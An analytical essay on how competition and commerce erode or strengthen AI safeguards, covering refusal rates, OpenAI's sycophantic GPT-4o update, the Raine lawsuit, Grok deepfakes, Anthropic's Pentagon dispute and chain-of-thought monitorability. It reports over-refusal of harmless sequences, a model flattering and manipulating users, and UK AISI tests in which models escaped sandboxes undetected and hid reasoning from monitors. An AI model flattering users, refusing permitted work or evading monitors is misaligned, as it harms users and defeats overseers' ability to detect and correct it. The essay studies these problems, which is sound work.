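Refusals can also obstruct safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether Claude models could screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never declined, but it cleared every toxin. It also cleared all but one of the harmless sequences, so a low false-alarm rate may only mean that a model is failing to detect hazards.

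Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and 0.4% of the harmless ones. The filter will block about 420 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Automatic braking has the same problem, since real emergencies take up a tiny fraction of driving time.

A company whose customers complain about refusals can pay for a larger filter, which *Constitutional Classifiers* found made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions at the same level of protection. It can also set the existing filter to block less often, which costs nothing. Customers get fewer refusals either way and can't tell which change the company made.

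The safety argument for loosening an AI model's filter is usually weaker than the one for loosening a car's automatic braking, because a car that brakes for a shadow can cause a crash, while a chemist whose request is refused is rarely in danger. The commercial argument is just as strong, though, because the chemist is a paying customer and the people harmed when the filter misses a dangerous request usually aren't.

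### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers and rewarding those that score well on several measures. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

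The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before launches, so it had to weigh those impressions against the good results. The company released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night after the launch and began restoring the previous version the next day.

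OpenAI accidentally weakened one safeguard, the measure that discouraged sycophancy, and then deliberately overruled another, its testers' judgement. The effect on risk is harder to establish. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy could affect users' mental health, but it published no estimate of how many people the update harmed in the few days it was in use.

User ratings are a poor way to detect this kind of harm. If an update slightly pleases most people and seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 users will probably include nobody the update would harm, and the ratings will go up.

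OpenAI's account doesn't mention competitors. As in El and Zou's experiment, rewarding a model for pleasing its audience could have this effect even without rivals. But competition may have led OpenAI to give more weight to what users liked, since users could easily switch to another chatbot.

The case also complicates the lesson from hospitals and inspection garages that competition tends to strengthen safeguards that protect paying customers. Here the customers were the people at risk, and those in the trial liked the update. Competition protects customers only if they can recognise the harm, and people find it hard to tell when they are being flattered.

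The rollback led OpenAI to promise that it would test for sycophancy before launches and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials looked good. In September 2026 it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over dishonesty, which is consistent with that promise.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They make separate allegations about the launch of GPT-4o and about the rules OpenAI later gave it.

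The allegation about the launch is more relevant to competition. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports the family's claim that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". OpenAI has confirmed that the main tests took only a week, but not that competition with Google was the reason. GPT-4o came out the day before Google's annual developer conference began, which fits the claim, but OpenAI might have chosen the date for publicity without shortening any tests to meet it. The lawsuit could settle the question if it reveals internal messages about the launch date.

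The family added the allegation about the rules in October 2025. It concerns OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Particle.news' *Family’s Amended Suit Says OpenAI Weakened ChatGPT Self-Harm Rules Before Teen’s Death* says the complaint cites two versions:

- The May 2024 version told the model not to end conversations in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts.
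- The February 2025 version treated self-harm as a "risky situation" that called for extra care. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025), the family says this version also took the subject off a list where it had previously appeared.

*News Alert* (2025), a summary from the family's side, says OpenAI made both changes to get people to use the product more. TIME (2025) reports that the original complaint alleged reckless indifference, while the amended one alleges intentional misconduct. The family's lawyers must prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

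OpenAI denies responsibility. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI argues Raine broke the terms of use and deliberately got around the safety measures, and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. OpenAI also says the complaint quotes his conversations selectively, according to TechSpot.

Anyone can compare the versions of the Model Spec, so a court should be able to establish fairly easily that the rules changed. It is less clear that the changes removed a safeguard. A model that ends the conversation may leave a suicidal person alone, so an instruction to keep talking could be a sincere attempt to help. In that case OpenAI replaced one safeguard with another, and the new one depended on the model responding well over a very long series of conversations. The Model Spec also describes only intended behaviour, and a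 trained model may behave differently.

Gizmodo reports the family's claim that Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing fits a harmful rule change, but it also fits Raine becoming more unwell, or other changes that OpenAI made to the model that winter. The sycophantic update can't have contributed, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after his death. One person's record isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI could get much better evidence by comparing many users' conversations from before and after February 2025.

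Increasing engagement and beating Google are different motives, since even a company with no rivals would profit from people using its product more. The family could therefore prove its claim about the rules without showing that competition was the reason.

No court has yet decided these questions. A San Francisco judge combined the Raine case with 12 others in January 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 cases by December. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect it from the stricter standards of product liability law. How this is resolved will affect how much a weakened safeguard can cost any company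 that sells a chatbot.

### Grok's image tools

In early January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, cited by The Decoder, estimated that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or revealing images an hour. Not all of those images would have been illegal.

xAI first answered press questions with the words "legacy media lies", according to PBS. On 9 January it limited image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Five days later it stopped everyone, including subscribers, from using the Grok account on X to edit photos of real people into revealing clothing. DW quotes a further measure that blocked users from generating such images of real people, but only in places where this is illegal.

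xAI added safeguards late. It never put some of the protection in place, so the first of the three questions, whether it removed a layer, has no clear answer. The question about risk has a better answer than in most AI cases, because the harm was visible and the missing safeguard was obvious.

Some evidence suggests that competition encourages weaker safeguards. Mexico Business News' *xAI Restricts Grok Image Editing Amid Global Deepfake Crackdown* describes Grok as a direct competitor to OpenAI's and Google's models, built with minimal moderation and later given a "spicy mode". Fewer restrictions helped to distinguish it from its rivals. But Musk also objected to what he called "woke" technology companies, so he might have chosen light moderation even without competition.

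The restrictions came after investigations and a public outcry, not because Grok's users asked for them. The people in the images were often not customers. Charging for the tool made users easier to identify, but as the only restriction it would also have let xAI earn money from the abuse. The location block depends on where the user is, so someone in a country that bans such images could still appear in one made elsewhere.

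### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Sometimes a large customer asks an AI company to remove a safeguard. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to require AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the history from a court opinion. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop both limits, and it refused.

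The government's response went far beyond switching suppliers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. In August the San Francisco court struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, by two votes to one. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars. It had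 an interest in claiming large losses, but losing the military as a customer was certainly expensive.

The limits in Anthropic's contract added an unusual safety layer to the law and the military's own rules by giving a second organisation the power to refuse a dangerous use. Anthropic argued that AI wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. The Pentagon considered the law a sufficient limit.

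The appeals court's majority worried about false alarms, describing the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This is the military version of phantom braking, and it is a serious concern if a model might stop working mid-operation. It is a weaker objection to a limit that both sides understand in advance, because the military can plan around the limit.

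The direct pressure came from the Pentagon, but its power as a buyer depended on Anthropic's competitors. If every capable supplier had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, build its own models or force the companies to comply. Because other suppliers were available, it could replace Claude. In June 2026, the department's technology chief said it had completed about two-thirds of the move to competing providers, according to MeriTalk.

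Anthropic kept its safeguard but lost most of its ability to affect what the military did. If the replacement suppliers accepted "any lawful use" without conditions, the limits disappeared from the Pentagon's systems almost as completely as if Anthropic had dropped them. If the suppliers negotiated similar limits, some protection survived. In either case, other companies have seen what can happen to a company that refuses, and may give way sooner when a large customer asks.

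### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic also limited its own sales in April 2026, without a customer or court forcing it to. It restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Only selected organisations could use it, to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

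On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Customers still got answers to those requests, but perhaps worse ones than Claude Fable 5 would have given.

A false alarm does less harm if the request is rerouted to a weaker model than if it is refused, so a filter that reroutes can act on weaker suspicion. If a false alarm does harm *C* and a missed danger does harm *H*, a filter should act whenever the probability of danger is above *C* / (*C* + *H*). Suppose a missed danger does 1,000 units of harm, a wrongful refusal does 10 and a wrongful rerouting does 2. A filter that refuses should then act when the probability is above about 1%, and a filter that reroutes should act when it is above about 0.2%. Rerouting can therefore catch more dangerous requests while keeping the harm from false alarms tolerable,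 provided that the weaker model can't give the same dangerous help.

Both decisions had a commercial cost, because Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview widely in April and given every Fable customer the full model on every request. Anthropic added these safeguards despite competition. But if its rivals were close to the trend Epoch measured, it could wait two months without much risk of being overtaken. A company level with its rivals might have found the same delay much harder.

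The restrictions may also have helped Anthropic's business. Announcing that a model is too capable for general release is good advertising, and the organisations that used it early could become loyal customers. Companies that use AI for sensitive work also have reason to prefer a supplier known for caution. OpenAI advertises its safeguards too. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of protection from research to public release under the heading "defense in depth".

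Competition can strengthen safeguards when customers value safety, as it did when some Chinese carmakers added lidar. But users notice rerouting mainly when it gets in their way, so its benefit to Anthropic's reputation has to make up for the annoyance it causes.

### Reasoning that people can read

A safety layer can also fade without anyone deciding to remove it. Many AI models work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People, or more often another AI model, can read those steps for signs that the model is planning something harmful. Developers introduced written reasoning mainly because it made models better at hard problems, and they got the added protection with almost no extra effort.

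Monitoring a model's written reasoning works as a safeguard only if the model needs the written steps for difficult work and is unable or unwilling to control what they reveal. In a study at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when the underlying model is better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text produced by other models can both make models better at controlling their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues caution that their measures are imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

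This is gloomier than what OpenAI reported in March. OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and that this ability fell quickly with more training after the initial stage. It called the result good news for monitoring.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found signs of the decline in models it tested before release. It had warned in May that oversight could weaken, in a report that drew on 25 interviews with experts. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives these figures:

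| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written steps, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alert | Below 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) and 32% (a newer, unnamed model) |

The sandbox result is less alarming than it sounds, because UK AISI told the models to try to escape, used a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and left out the runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused about as often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about one in six of all its runs there. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse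 on its own.

The monitor in that test saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning. If greater capability makes both harder to interpret, monitoring actions is a poor backup for monitoring reasoning. The same improvement in the model could weaken both safeguards, even though they work differently, which would be a common-cause failure.

Some of the loss of visible reasoning may be a company's choice. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI was trying a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. A company can decide not to adopt a particular architecture, but it can't easily avoid making its model better at predicting text, since that is much of what building a better model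 means.

Competition could erode this layer even if no company wants to lose it. Suppose a new architecture makes a model 20% cheaper to run but its reasoning harder to read. A company that rejects it has to charge more than its rivals or accept lower profits, and customers will see the difference in price but not the protection lost in the cheaper model. This cost is the "safety tax" that Dung and Mai predict companies will avoid. The argument is plausible but untested, since there is no public evidence yet that a developer has adopted such a design because a rival was about to.

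### Changes that nobody announces

Outsiders learn about a weakened safeguard mainly when the company announces it, when somebody sues or when the effects are obvious. OpenAI didn't announce the sycophantic GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but millions of people talk to ChatGPT, so a change in its personality was hard to miss. A change that only made it easier to get help with a weapon might have gone unnoticed for months, because few people would ask and those who succeeded would have no reason to report it.

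The known cases therefore can't show how often companies weaken safeguards. They over-represent changes that ordinary users notice, and companies large enough to attract journalists and lawyers. They may also over-represent added safeguards, since companies have an incentive to publicise those.

Independent testers could look for unannounced changes by sending a model the same requests every month, but small changes are hard to detect. If a company loosened a filter so that it missed 2% of dangerous requests instead of 1%, testers would need to send about 2,300 dangerous requests before the change and another 2,300 after it to have a good chance of noticing. The company might well block their accounts before they had sent that many.

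It is even harder for outsiders to check whether a model's reasoning is readable. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models leave their reasoning out of answers by default, and that OpenAI gives customers only summaries. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish indicators for five conditions that monitoring depends on. The conditions form a chain, so if several failed at once, the earliest failure would suggest where the problem began. If developers published similar figures for filters, such as the share of dangerous test requests that got through each month, outsiders could see a safeguard weaken before anyone was hurt.
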